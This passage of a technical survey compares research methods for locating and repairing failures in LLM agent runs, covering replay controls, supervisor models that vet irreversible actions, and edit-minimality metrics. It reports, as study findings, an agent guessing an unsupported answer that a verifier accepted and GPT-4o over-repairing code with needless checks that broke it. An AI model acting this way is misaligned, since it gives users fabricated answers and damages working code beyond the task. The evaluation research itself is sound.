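
For MBPP, the paper lists 523 passes and 488 failures, which add up to 1,011, but gives a total of 947. The repair rate of 41.2% is based on the 488 failures, while the final accuracy of 76.4% is based on the total of 947, so at least one of these percentages is wrong.

The other is "CRS precision", the share of flagged steps for which some replacement turns failure into success. CausalFlow flags steps for that reason, so the score should always be 100%. The reported values are between 68% and 84%, which suggests that the measurement used new proposals or new reruns. If so, the score measures how often a success can be repeated, which is useful but isn't evidence that the flagged step caused the failure.

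### DoVer: guess the faulty step, then test the guess

Testing every step gets expensive when a run has a hundred of them. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, have a model guess which step is at fault and test only that guess. Their method is for multi-agent systems in which one agent, the orchestrator, makes a plan and instructs the others. It works in four stages:

1. A model splits the failed run into separate trials, with a new trial wherever the orchestrator made a new plan.
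2. For each trial, the model names the step and the agent at fault and gives a reason.
3. It then writes an edit, either to the plan or to one of the orchestrator's instructions.
4. The system restores its saved state from just before that point, inserts the edit and continues. Ma and colleagues ran each edit three times to reduce the effect of chance.

Suppose the shop's orchestrator had told a search agent to "find the refund policy". DoVer could change the instruction to "find the refund policy in force today", but it wouldn't change the search agent or its tools.

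The guesses need testing because models are bad at finding the faulty step in a long record. On a set of difficult runs, GPT-4o picked the same step as human annotators in 6% of cases. Numbering the steps and adding the annotators' guidelines raised this to 24%. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the runs and found the annotators' choice uncertain in 14, often because the run contained several trials with separate errors. Many failures may have no single faulty step, like the refund, which three different changes could fix.

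The main results come from GPT-4o, a model from 2024:

| Tasks | Failed runs | Trials edited | Reruns that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 26 | 72 | 17.6% |
| GAIA (questions for a general assistant), mixed levels | 26 | 99 | 17.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 26 | 63 | 27.5% |
| GSMPlus (variations on school maths problems) | 214 | 198 | 49.0% |

The last column is a share of reruns, so it can't be compared directly with CausalFlow's share of repaired failures. It also leaves out failures for which DoVer produced no edit, sometimes because the model wrongly decided there was no mistake. On GSMPlus, this happened in 73 of 214 cases.

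Ma and colleagues also tried two methods that criticise the finished run, one modelled on Self-Refine. Neither repaired any of the 26 failures on the mixed GAIA tasks. The researchers explain that the first error is often too far from the final answer for a late critique to help. This seems right for long web tasks, but the comparison was uneven. DoVer edited about four trials per failure and ran each edit three times, so it had about 12 chances while the other methods had one. As in CausalFlow, the diagnosis and repair prompts contained the correct answer and an instruction not to reveal it in the edit.

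The experiments also lacked a control run without an edit. When *MASIF* replayed the original step unchanged, using different models, 42.1% of failures on GSMPlus turned into successes, but only 2.7% did on GAIA. The maths result is therefore weak evidence that the edits worked, while the web results are more convincing.

DoVer usefully checks whether the agents carried out the edit. In one failed run, the diagnosis was that the browsing agent couldn't find a data file. The edit told the agent to open the file, which it had already done. The agent followed the instruction, the run failed again, and DoVer could reject the diagnosis. CausalFlow would give this step a score of 0, the same as for a correct diagnosis with a badly written repair.

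On the web tasks, between 29% and 67% of the tests were inconclusive, often because the agents couldn't carry out the edited instruction. For example, one edited instruction was to go straight to the bottom of an article, but the browsing agent had no tool for this and scrolled down a single page. After the researchers added the tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

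In the multi-agent study by Luan and colleagues, a single guided edit repaired 20.15% of failures, about three times as many as the best full-rerun method repaired in three tries.

### TRACE and FIX: repair what is wrong now

CausalFlow and DoVer both go back to an earlier step, but in a live shop that doesn't undo the €60 payment. The right repair is to pay the missing €60, which isn't a corrected version of any step in the trace.

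*From Trace to Fix* (Huang and Lim, 2026) presents a method for cases like this. In one example, an agent has to recover lost database records. An early command runs without an error message but deletes the only file that contains six of the records. The agent later rebuilds the file, deletes it again in the same way, and runs out of time. Correcting the last error in the trace would not bring the records back.

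The method has two parts. One of them, TRACE, looks for the cause of the failure. It keeps a list of what the task requires and the evidence that each requirement is met. If a later action changes a file or record that the evidence depends on, the evidence no longer counts. A language model then ranks the earlier events by how likely they are to have caused the unmet requirements. In the refund case, the unmet requirement is that the customer has received €120, and likely causes include the €60 payment and the search that led to it.

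FIX chooses whether to run a check, make a repair, let the agent carry on or submit the work as it stands. A language model predicts the result of each action, and an ordinary program uses these predictions to choose the one with the best predicted outcome over the next two steps. After each action, FIX updates the list of unmet requirements and plans again. If nothing is wrong any more, it makes no repair, even if the trace contains an error.

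Checks and repairs share a limited budget, so a thorough diagnosis can leave too little for the repair. In one run, eight checks and two repairs used all 12 units before the system could verify the repairs, and the task failed.

To test FIX separately, Huang and Lim gave several methods the same verified information about the fault in 120 failed runs:

| Method | Tasks recovered | Harmful interventions |
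|---|---|---|
| The same agent simply continues | 35.0% | 0% |
| A fresh agent attempts the repair | 42.5% | 5.8% |
| Most informative check first, with budget reserved for repair | 61.7% | 3.3% |
| FIX | 67.5% | 2.5% |

An intervention counts as harmful if it was unnecessary or damaged the state of the task. For FIX, the 2.5% is three cases out of 120. FIX solved only seven more cases than the simpler rule that reserves some budget for repair, and in an earlier test on 24 cases, each solved 16. Most of the benefit may therefore come from not spending the whole budget on diagnosis.

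In a separate test on 200 failures, TRACE's first choice was the right event in 68.0% of cases, compared with 42.0% for a model that read the ordinary trace. Huang and Lim then tested the two parts separately and together on 60 tasks. The recovery rate was 31.7% with neither part, 43.3% with TRACE alone, 45.0% with FIX alone and 66.7% with both. Finding the fault and repairing it each helped, and using both raised the recovery rate by more than the sum of the separate gains.

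These results need some caution because the paper mixes measurements with plans. One figure includes target values for experiments that had no results yet, and the collection of 1,500 failed runs that the paper describes is also a target. The method also requires someone to list the possible checks and repairs in advance, assign each a cost, and provide an independent verifier. A shop could do this for refunds but probably not for every request its agent might receive.

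### Hiding the answer and counting the damage

Some newer methods avoid particular weaknesses in CausalFlow's evaluation. In *VERSE* (2026), which works on coding agents, the model that proposes repairs sees the task, the trace and the failing tests but never the reference solution, so the solution cannot leak into a repair. A repair counts only if a second replay also solves the task, which makes a lucky success less likely.

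*DAAF* (2026) reports damage as well as repairs. It changes a stored part of the agent system instead of a step in one trace, so a repair also affects later tasks. On telecom tasks not used to develop the repairs, it fixed 62.65% of failures but broke 3.23% of the tasks that had worked before. By the break-even formula, a change with these rates raises the accuracy of any agent that starts below about 95%. An agent that starts at 80% would gain about 10 percentage points.

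## Was it the repair, or luck on a second run?

Every replacement that CausalFlow tries is also another chance for the run to succeed by luck. Suppose that a failed run has a probability q of succeeding when the agent continues from some step with nothing corrected. If a method makes K tries at each of n steps, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − q)^(Kn)

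Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured an average q of 3.5% on failures they had selected because the agent rarely recovered from them by itself. With three tries at each of ten steps, the formula gives 1 − 0.965³⁰, or about 66%. A method whose changes had no effect could therefore appear to repair about two thirds of these failures. Three tries at one step have about a 10% chance of producing a lucky success, so on average one of the ten steps would wrongly appear to have caused the failure.

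With an average recovery rate of 3.5%, chance could repair at most 66% of failures, and it would repair fewer because some failures are more likely to recover than others. For example, if half of them recovered 7% of the time and the other half never did, the average would still be 3.5%, but chance would repair only 44%.

CausalFlow could make about 25 tries per failure on school maths, so if each try had a chance q of about 3% of succeeding by luck, that would be enough to produce its repair rate of 52.4%. Luck probably doesn't explain all of it, since about 60% of single proposals succeeded in a later test. Where Bonagiri and colleagues had a language model predict the outcome, q would also include the chance that this model approves a change that doesn't work.

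How large q is depends heavily on the task. *MASIF* contains measurements for seven combinations of agent system and task. The researchers restored each failed run to the state just before a small error, replayed the agent's original step, and let the run continue. This control is a placebo replay. They then did the same with a corrected step, written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each row covers 50 failed runs:

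| System and tasks | Success after placebo replay | Success after corrected step |
|---|---|---|
| MathChat, general knowledge | 1.0% | 42.0% |
| MetaGPT, general knowledge | 1.0% | 47.2% |
| ChatDev, general knowledge | 8.0% | 35.8% |
| MathChat, olympiad maths | 28.0% | 51.0% |
| MathChat, school maths | 42.1% | 49.4% |
| Magentic-One, assistant questions | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| MrlX, web research | 9.5% | 5.8% |

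More than half of the 51% fix rate on olympiad maths would have come from a second run without repair. In the last three rows, the difference between the two columns could be due to chance.

An agent can also succeed after a repair when it would have succeeded without one. *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026) includes a very small test on simulated household tasks, in which a model replanned its next three steps. Three of eight repairs succeeded, but only one did better than letting the agent carry on.

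### Holding the first part of the run fixed

SymTrace, the replay system that Luan and colleagues presented in August 2026, keeps the part before a correction constant in three steps:

1. During the original run, it records every request to a model or tool, the response, and the order of events.
2. For a replay, it restarts the agents. Whenever they make a request, it checks that the request matches the one recorded at that position and returns the recorded response. A mismatch ends the replay.
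3. At the chosen step, it adds a repair instruction to the request. From there on, the models and tools run live.

If the repair came at step 2 of the refund, the agent would get the same order details as before and then search again. A repair after step 5 would be less reliable, because the record would include the €60 payment but a freshly started test database would not. Luan and colleagues acknowledge this limit but did not exclude the cases it might affect.

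SymTrace was applied to SymFail, a collection of 536 failures from 200 web tasks. Three multi-agent systems (AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One), all running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had each attempted every task once. For each failure, human annotators marked the earliest step with a visible error that could be corrected. The three initial annotators all picked the same step in 74% of cases.

The repair method doesn't use these annotations. Fixed rules look for four symptoms: a step breaks a stated requirement, repeats earlier work without progress, carries on despite an unresolved error, or doesn't match the agent's own plan. A language model, which doesn't see the correct answer, confirms or rejects each suspicion. At the first step with a high enough score, SymTrace tells the agent what looks wrong, quotes the evidence, and asks it to revise the step. The table compares this with five alternatives:

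| Method | Attempts per failure | Failures repaired, out of 536 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention at a suspicious step | 1 | 108 (20.15%) |
| Blind retry | up to 3 | 37 (6.90%) |
| Self-reflection | up to 3 | 23 (4.29%) |
| Critic | up to 3 | 20 (3.73%) |
| Intervention at a random step | 1 | 20 (3.73%) |
| Intervention at the last step | 1 | 7 (1.31%) |

Self-reflection and the critic did no better than blind retries, but both were weak versions. They received only the failed run's final answer, not its trace, so they had little information for diagnosing the error.

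A first success can be luck too. Luan and colleagues repeated each of 54 successful runs three times. For 39 of those runs, at least one repeat failed, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed overall. On these tasks, a repair loop that mistakenly reran a successful run would replace it with a failure about half the time.

One case shows how a verifier can accept a lucky guess. The task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, but the web pages that the agents retrieved didn't contain the weather records. The system answered that it couldn't determine the rate, both after self-reflection and after criticism. On the blind retry, it answered 30%, based on what it called general historical patterns. The verifier accepted this because 30% was the expected answer. The totals therefore include the guess as a repair and the two honest answers as failures.

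### How much of the 20% comes from finding the right step?

We can't tell from the experiment, because the step and the instruction changed together. The agent received a specific complaint with evidence at a suspicious step, but at a random step it was only told to check the task requirements and correct any issue. Separating their effects would require giving the specific complaint at a random step, or the generic instruction at a suspicious one.

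There is also no control for restarting at the suspicious step. Luan and colleagues did replay runs without any instruction, starting from the step annotators had marked, but only to see whether the same failure returned. The failure returned in 80.78% of these replays, compared with 67.97% of full reruns. They don't report how many of the remaining 19% succeeded, but judging by the full reruns, probably few did.

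Blind retries got up to three attempts per failure and the intervention only one, but this may not have given the retries a real advantage, because the log records too few model calls for them. They repaired 37 failures and left 499 unrepaired after three attempts each, which implies at least 1,534 attempts. The log contains only 1,021 calls for these attempts, although a working multi-agent run needs at least one call and normally several. Either the log is incomplete or many attempts crashed early, and crashed attempts count as failures. The single interventions made 1,328 calls.

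The prompt for the three rerun methods may also have made them perform worse. It asked for only the final answer and a note about "what evidence would be needed", which could encourage an agent to guess instead of looking something up. The suspicious step's advantage over the random step doesn't depend on these reruns, so it is the more reliable result.

All 536 runs were known failures, and the method flagged something suspicious in every one. Luan and colleagues don't report how often it would interrupt a run that was going well.

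### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

ReplayRCA, published in October 2026, makes the placebo replay part of the score. It takes place in a simulated online shop much like the one in the refund example. Agents compensate customers for late deliveries, handle product recalls and correct stock records, and they can fall for traps such as an outdated policy document. A program compares the final state of the shop with the correct one, to the cent. When an agent fails, another model reads the trace, picks one step and proposes one replacement action. Canale and Soulis then score the proposal as follows:

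1. They restore the shop to its state just before the chosen step, by executing the earlier actions again and checking that every result is identical to the recorded one.
2. They execute the replacement action and let the original agent finish the task. They do this k = 5 times.
3. They go back to the same state, execute the agent's original action instead, and again let the agent finish five times.

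The score is the net gain:

net gain = (successes after the replacement) / k − (successes after the original action) / k

The model that proposes the repair can't pass advice to the agent. The system discards its free-text explanations and shortens its other text, so the proposal can work only through the action itself.

In the paper's worked example, a customer was owed compensation for late deliveries, and the agent failed because its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Grok 4.7's proposal had this result:

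| Step | Replacement | Success after replacement | Success after placebo | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 of 44 | A new email to the customer | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 points |

The net gain can also be negative. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the amount of a refund at step 42 of the same run. None of the five continuations succeeded after this change, compared with three of five after the placebo, for a net gain of −60 points. A plain fix rate would record this harmful proposal as merely useless.

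The two placebos also reveal a weakness of the method. At step 43, the placebo sends the faulty email again, so the agent starts with its mistake already repeated. At step 42, the placebo repeats a refund, and the agent then writes a fresh email. The step 42 placebo is therefore a blind retry of step 43, and it succeeded in three of five runs. Grok's new email gained 40 points over that retry, compared with 80 over the step 43 placebo, and with only five runs on each side, even the 40-point gain could be chance. At the final step of a run, the placebo can never succeed, because it reproduces the recorded ending.

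A placebo replay therefore compares the new action with the old one, but not with what the agent would do if it chose again. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a control for that comparison, in which the same model draws a new version of the step and the run continues from there. So far, its validation covers only synthetic examples.

### Results on known failures

For the main test, Canale and Soulis selected 62 failures where another run was unlikely to succeed by luck. In each case, the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task and succeeded in at most one of five placebo replays from its first irreversible action, such as a refund or an email. These replays had an average success rate of 3.5%, the figure used above. The agents were small models, and their failed runs averaged 66 steps.

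Of the thirteen frontier models that proposed repairs, Grok 4.7 had the highest net gain, at 51.3 percentage points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, at 32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model repairs best. When Haiku could reason for longer, its net gain rose to 47.4 points. A model's net gain was only loosely related to how often it picked the same step as the other models.

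As a baseline, Canale and Soulis replayed the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step. The agent succeeded 27.7% of the time, with a net gain of −0.6 points. The net gain has to be close to zero because the same procedure is on both sides of the subtraction. The 27.7% success rate is about eight times the 3.5% measured on the same failures from the first irreversible action. This is probably because many of the randomly chosen steps come before the mistake, so the agent still has a chance to avoid it.

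A method that tries changes at every step benefits from this higher rate. One ineffective try at each of ten steps could produce a success in up to 96% of failures, by the formula at the start. The true figure would be lower, because some of the 62 failures recovered easily and others hardly at all.

Canale and Soulis write that the placebo removes this 27.7% from every model's score. The deductions in their table are smaller, from about 2 to 12 points, because the models mostly chose steps where the agent seldom recovered by itself. For Grok, the deduction reduced a fix rate of 55.8% to a net gain of 51.3 points.

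GPT-6.1 Sol gained 45.2 points when it could choose which step to change, but 28.1 when it had to change the last one. Five of the 62 failures weren't fixed by any of the 13 models, perhaps because the agent had made several mistakes that one action couldn't correct.

### Stepping in before the damage

Repairing a run afterwards requires a shop that can be reset. In a second test, a supervising model monitored the run and checked each irreversible action before the agent carried it out. It could let the action proceed or replace it, but it could make only one replacement per run. In the refund example, it could replace the €60 payment at step 5 with a lookup of the current policy, before any money left the account.

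The supervisors didn't know which runs would fail. Canale and Soulis mixed the 62 failures with 25 runs that had succeeded:

| Supervisor | Failing runs interrupted, out of 62 | Net gain on failing runs | False alarms, out of 25 | Net gain on succeeding runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 | +45.5 | 2 | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 | +43.5 | 3 | +0.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 | +35.5 | 1 | 0.0 |
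| GPT-6 Luna | 62 | +32.9 | 8 | +0.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 | +30.6 | 3 | 0.0 |

The false alarms did almost no harm. In most of them, the supervisor replaced the agent's refund or email with its own, and the agent still completed the task.

That result probably understates the risk, because the 25 successes were unusually robust. Canale and Soulis kept only runs that succeeded in at least four of five placebo replays, whereas successful runs in SymFail's web tasks failed more than half the time when repeated. Of the 25 successes, 18 came from Qwen 3.8 Flash, the strongest agent, which produced none of the failures, so a supervisor could in principle have recognised the weaker agents by their style and interrupted only them. That seems unlikely, because supervisors raised false alarms on 18% of Qwen's successes and 8% of the weaker agents' successes.

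DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did well as a supervisor partly by supervising itself. It had produced 41 of the 62 failures while working without extended reasoning, but when supervising, it reasoned at length before each decision. Letting the agent reason from the start might be a simpler way to get some of the same gain, though the study didn't test this.

Four of the supervisors also proposed repairs for the same 62 failures after the runs had ended. Three did about equally well live and after the fact. GPT-6.1 Sol gained 45.2 points after the fact but only 30.6 live, a statistically significant difference. Live, it tended to step in early and make the agent read something, which it did in 81% of its interventions on failing runs, compared with 41% to 48% for the others. An agent that has read the right policy can still apply it wrongly ten steps later. After the fact, both the failure and its location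 were visible to Sol, so it could place its correction at the mistake.

One model out of four is weak evidence of a general gap between explaining failures and preventing them, but it shows that diagnosing failures well doesn't guarantee supervising well.

### Is the restored run still the same run?

All these comparisons assume that a replay returns the agent to its earlier situation. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) tested this assumption on 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. They reran the recorded code without calling a model, so nothing should have changed. With the declared settings, only 42 runs reproduced the recorded outputs, database changes and verdict. Resetting the random-number generator before every step raised this to 68.

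Most of the additional runs differed only in printed text, such as the expiry of a login token, but in four the database differed. Even reconstructions that passed every check could behave differently. Liu and Lu reconstructed one run in two ways that both passed, then added the same short program to each. The program could add an entry to a playlist in one version, but in the other the app refused access because the two versions held different login tokens.

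Copies restored from the same saved state can behave alike and still differ from the original run, so the common safeguard of comparing the copies with one another isn't enough. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states in an environment where tools fail at random, and continued each with a fixed program instead of a model. The restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states lacked the current position of the random-number generator. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that too, all the differences disappeared.

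None of these differences changed the final outcome in their experiment, so a researcher who checked only for success would have missed them. Imperfect restoration doesn't bias the net gain if the repair and the placebo start from the same restored state, but the result may then apply to a slightly different run from the one that failed. Canale and Soulis reduce this risk by using a shop where the same actions always have the same effects.

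### Why a targeted change wins on web tasks and loses on short functions

The SymFail result seems to contradict Jha's experiment on single functions, in which fresh attempts did better than rewriting the most suspicious lines. The two studies differ in almost everything:

| | Web tasks, Luan and colleagues | Single functions, Jha |
|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | Everything before the chosen step | The code before and after the chosen lines |
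| What the model generates again | The step and the whole rest of the run | Typically one line |
| What it learns about the error | A symptom, with evidence from the trace | Nothing |
| Targeted repair | 20.15% in one attempt | 6.8% within 16 attempts |
| Fresh attempts | 6.90% within three | 27.8% within 16 |

The most obvious difference is how much the model can change. After a new search at step 2 of the refund, the agent can draw a different conclusion at step 3 and pay a different amount at step 5. In Jha's edits, the surrounding code stayed the same, and the model often just restored the old lines. This can't be the whole explanation, because even among attempts that changed the program, Jha's edits succeeded less often than fresh solutions, at 8.5% against 11.3%.

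A targeted repair should also have a larger advantage over a fresh run when the task is long. Suppose an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and a single wrong step ruins the task. A fresh run of 60 steps then succeeds 30% of the time. If the first 39 steps were right and a repair corrects step 40, only 20 steps remain, and the chance of success rises to 67%. On a six-step task, a fresh run already succeeds 89% of the time, so there is little to gain from keeping the early steps. The advantage disappears if the steps that are kept contain an unnoticed error.

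Length explains less of the SymFail result than one might expect, though. When Luan and colleagues replayed runs up to the step the annotators had marked, 71% of the replays kept only two or three recorded events. The interventions may have started at other steps, but if those steps were similarly early, most interventions saved very little work.

That leaves the information about the error as a plausible cause. *From Finding to Fixing* (2026) offers some support from coding agents that work on whole software projects. Information about a bug's cause could raise the success rate beyond what its location alone achieved. Across 16,248 repair attempts, six methods for locating the fault didn't consistently raise the success rate, and more accurate locations didn't consistently lead to larger gains. Accurate locations did cut the tokens used for the repair by up to 39.2%, but finding them often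 used more tokens than they saved.

Written information isn't always necessary. In ReplayRCA, the agent saw only the result of one different action, with no explanation, and the better proposals still beat the placebo by about 50 points. The agent could redo everything after that action there, too. But Canale and Soulis didn't compare the proposals with fresh attempts at the whole task, so we don't know which would have done better.

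Whether a targeted repair beats a blind retry also depends on how often a fresh attempt succeeds. On short programs, blind retries are hard to beat, as Verma and İşcan also found. Jha's fresh solutions varied a lot, so sixteen of them covered many possibilities. On the web tasks, blind retries rarely succeeded and were therefore easier to beat, though some of them may never have run properly.

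## How small was the change, and does a small change mean little drift?

A repair can outperform the placebo and still change more than it has to. If an agent rewrites its whole plan to correct one search query, a person has more to check and more can break. Several methods therefore score how small a repair is. Most compare text, although two edits of the same length can have very different effects on what the agent does next.

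### Counting matching words

When several replacements for a step succeed, CausalFlow keeps the one with the highest minimality score. Bonagiri and colleagues define it as

minimality = (m / L) × (1 − ½ × (|x| − |y|) / L)

Here |x| and |y| are the numbers of tokens in the old and new steps, L is the larger of the two, and m is the number of positions where both steps have the same token. The example step is "issue refund of 26.55 to order 41035 today", where each word or number counts as one token. The table compares minimality with a score based on edit distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. That score is 1 − (edit distance / L).

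| Change to the step | Matching positions | Minimality | Edit-distance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26.55 becomes 53.10 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| "first" added at the front | 0 of 9 | 0 | 0.89 |
| "first" added at the end | 8 of 9 | 0.84 or 0.94 | 0.89 |

Doubling the payment changes one word out of eight, so the score is 7/8. Adding "first" at the front changes nothing important, but it moves every other word by one place, so no position matches and the score is 0.

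The last row has two values because the formula may contain a mistake. Bonagiri and colleagues describe the length term as a penalty, which suggests that they meant the absolute difference between |x| and |y|, giving a score of 0.84. As printed, the term is signed, so a longer replacement raises the score, in this case to 0.94. The gap grows with the amount of added text. A replacement that keeps the whole step and doubles its length by adding words at the end scores 0.375 with the absolute value and 0.625 without it, while deleting the second half of a step scores 0.375 either way. It is unclear from the paper which version produced its scores, but if the code follows the printed formula, CausalFlow favours repairs that add text at the end over repairs that remove it.

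### What CausalFlow's scores can show

The average minimality scores are as follows:

| Benchmark | CausalFlow | Self-Refine | Self-Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| MBPP | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| SealQA Hard | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| MedBrowseComp | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

An agent that repairs nothing scores 1.00, so a high score isn't an achievement by itself. Self-Refine repaired only 5 of 171 failures on GSM8K and may have left most answers unchanged, which probably explains its score of 0.99.

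Bonagiri and colleagues interpret the 0.01 on SealQA Hard as near-complete regeneration of the answer. That may be right, but adding a few words to the start of an otherwise similar answer would also bring the score close to zero. The comparison is also uneven, because CausalFlow's score covers only one step and not the later steps, which the method also regenerates. The other two methods don't work on separate steps, so their scores presumably cover the whole answer.

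To see how much the choice of metric matters, Bonagiri and colleagues generated five proposals per step and scored each one by position, edit distance and similarity of meaning. A model measures similarity of meaning by turning each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. The last three columns cover only steps with at least two successful proposals, where the choice of metric could change which one is kept.

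| Benchmark | Mean score: position | Mean score: edit distance | Mean score: meaning | Steps compared | Position and edit distance agree | Position and meaning agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 615 | 96% | 90% |
| MBPP | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 82 | 84% | 73% |
| SealQA Hard | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 48 | 58% | 54% |
| MedBrowseComp | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 106 | 58% | 52% |

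The paper highlights that position matching and edit distance agree on the smallest repair in 88% of steps overall. But 72% of those steps are school maths, and on the other three benchmarks together the two metrics agree on only about 67%. On the web tasks they agree on 58%, which is low, since two unrelated metrics would agree half the time on a step with two successful proposals. The choice of "minimal" repair on these tasks therefore depends heavily on the metric. Similarity of meaning doesn't help, because nearly every proposal scores around 0.9 or higher. Bonagiri and colleagues recommend edit distance for browsing tasks, which seems sensible because position matching can count every word after an insertion as changed.

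In the table, proposals on MedBrowseComp averaged 0.18 by position, yet the repairs in the main experiment averaged 0.84. Choosing the closest successful proposal raises the average, but probably not by that much unless the proposals in the two experiments were very different.

### How much of a code edit was necessary?

For code, researchers often have a reference fix, so they can compare a repair's size with the size needed. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines edit cost as the number of lines inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the number of lines in the faulty program. Its measure fixₚ counts a repair only if it passes all tests and its edit cost is at most p times that of the reference fix. If the reference changes 2 lines out of 20, its edit cost is 0.1, and a repair can change at most 2 lines to count under fix₁ and at most 4 under fix₂.

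The table gives results for a single attempt on Python programs and on Verilog, a language for designing chips:

| Model | Python, passes tests | Python, fix₁ | Verilog, passes tests | Verilog, fix₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.5% | 52.2% | 69.5% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4, asked for minimal changes | 86.9% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 22.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Qwen, trained for correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
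| Qwen, trained with an edit-aware reward | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

Training Qwen for correctness alone made it pass more tests but also made its edits larger. This suggests that models over-edit partly because a rewrite and a one-line fix get the same reward, so training doesn't favor the one-line fix.

The edit-aware reward gives it a reason. During training, the model makes several attempts at each faulty program. A wrong repair earns 0, and a correct one earns

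reward = 1 − β × P

where P lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the repair's edit cost relative to the other correct repairs of the same program. In the best setting, β was 0.05, and the penalty applied only when at least 80% of the attempts were correct. A repair one standard deviation larger than average then earns about 0.963, and one that is equally far below average earns 0.987. Any correct repair still earns far more than a wrong one, but when all attempts are correct, edit size is the only thing that distinguishes them.

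In one of the Python problems, a function should round halves away from zero, so 14.5 becomes 15 and −14.5 becomes −15. The faulty version rounded halves toward zero but handled everything else correctly, including empty input. The model trained with the edit-aware reward swapped the two rounding operations, changing two lines. The model trained for correctness alone rewrote the function, and its version no longer handled empty input and rounded −14.5 to −14.

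These are small or old models, and the Verilog test programs come from the same collection as the training programs, which may make the results in the last row look better than they should. Ke and colleagues point out that changing 1 line out of 3 has the same edit cost as changing 10 lines out of 30, although the larger change is more work to review. This doesn't affect fixₚ, because the length of the program cancels when one edit cost is divided by the other.

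### Newer models also change code that was right

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) measures how much of a repair was needed, whereas fixₚ accepts or rejects the repair as a whole. The benchmark plants bugs in working programs, so the necessary edits are known. Edit-level precision is the number of lines that had to change to fix the bugs the model fixed, divided by the number of lines it changed. Recall is the share of bugs fixed. The benchmark checks each bug separately by combining the model's edit for that bug with the reference fixes for the others and running the tests.

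If a program has two one-line bugs and a model fixes both by changing eight lines, its recall is 100% and its precision 25%. The published scores are a little more lenient, since they allow one or two extra lines per bug if the model's fix wouldn't work without them. The following results are for 484 programs with bugs that span several lines:

| Model | Passes all tests | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
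| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.1% | 85.6% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.3% | 83.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.8% | 83.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 68.6% | 59.1% | 37.1% |

GPT-5.5 passed the tests more often than Claude Opus 4.7 but made less precise edits, so a pass rate alone wouldn't reveal the difference in precision. All of these models now have successors.

Precision also depends on the instructions, so developers who want small repairs can start by asking for them. The prompts in the main experiments included an instruction to make minimal edits. In a test on programs with one-line bugs, when the prompt left this instruction out, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 percentage points and GPT-5.1-Codex's was below 20%.

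Repair loops of up to three further attempts helped models fix more bugs and pass more tests, but the precision of their edits mostly stayed level or fell, even when the models could see the test results. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached only about 50% precision with test feedback. The explanation given with the benchmark is that the loops succeed by changing more of the program, which fits these results.

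Low precision doesn't always mean harm. In an inspection of repairs that passed the tests, 66.8% of the imprecise edits changed code that was already correct, 9.8% added redundant checks, and 1.9% fixed real bugs that the reference solution had missed. The precision measure penalises even these fixes. Harm is clearest in the repairs that failed the tests despite some correct edits. In 39.2% of them, the model had fixed every planted bug but broken something else.

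### Extra safety checks that added a fault

Unnecessary edits can do damage even when the tests pass. In *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement*, Ho, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) studied regression bugs, which appear when a change to a program breaks something that used to work. They examined 59 of GPT-4o's failed repairs and classified seven (11.86%) as over-repair. The most common problem was wrong diagnosis, at 44.07%.

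One of the seven concerned a program that decodes messages from tracking devices. The correct fix was a single check that at least two bytes remained before the program read a device's status. GPT-4o added six checks at four points. Three were unnecessary, and another made the program skip reading the device's time when only two or three bytes were left. The program then read part of the time as the status and recorded a wrong position. The tests passed because none contained such an incomplete message.

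More information about the cause of a bug can keep a repair small. In another case, GPT-4o found the right fix whether or not it saw the change that had introduced the bug. When it didn't see that change, it also edited similar code elsewhere that was unrelated to the failure.

### Can any part of the repair be left out?

Under a set-based definition, a repair is minimal if it works as a whole and stops working when any part is removed. Counting words or lines doesn't show whether a repair is minimal, because a long repair can need every part and a short one can contain something unnecessary.

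Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, apply the idea to systems of several agents. They look for all minimal sets of messages whose correction turns a failure into a success, and call the result a minimal repair family. In the original refund, correcting any one of the search, the reasoning or the payment is enough, so the family is {2}, {3}, {5}. Suppose instead that one agent pays the refund, another writes to the customer, and each has separately used the outdated policy. If the verifier checks both the payment and the message to the customer, neither correction is enough alone, and the family's only member is the set containing both messages. A method that tests one step at a time, as CausalFlow does, would find no repair.

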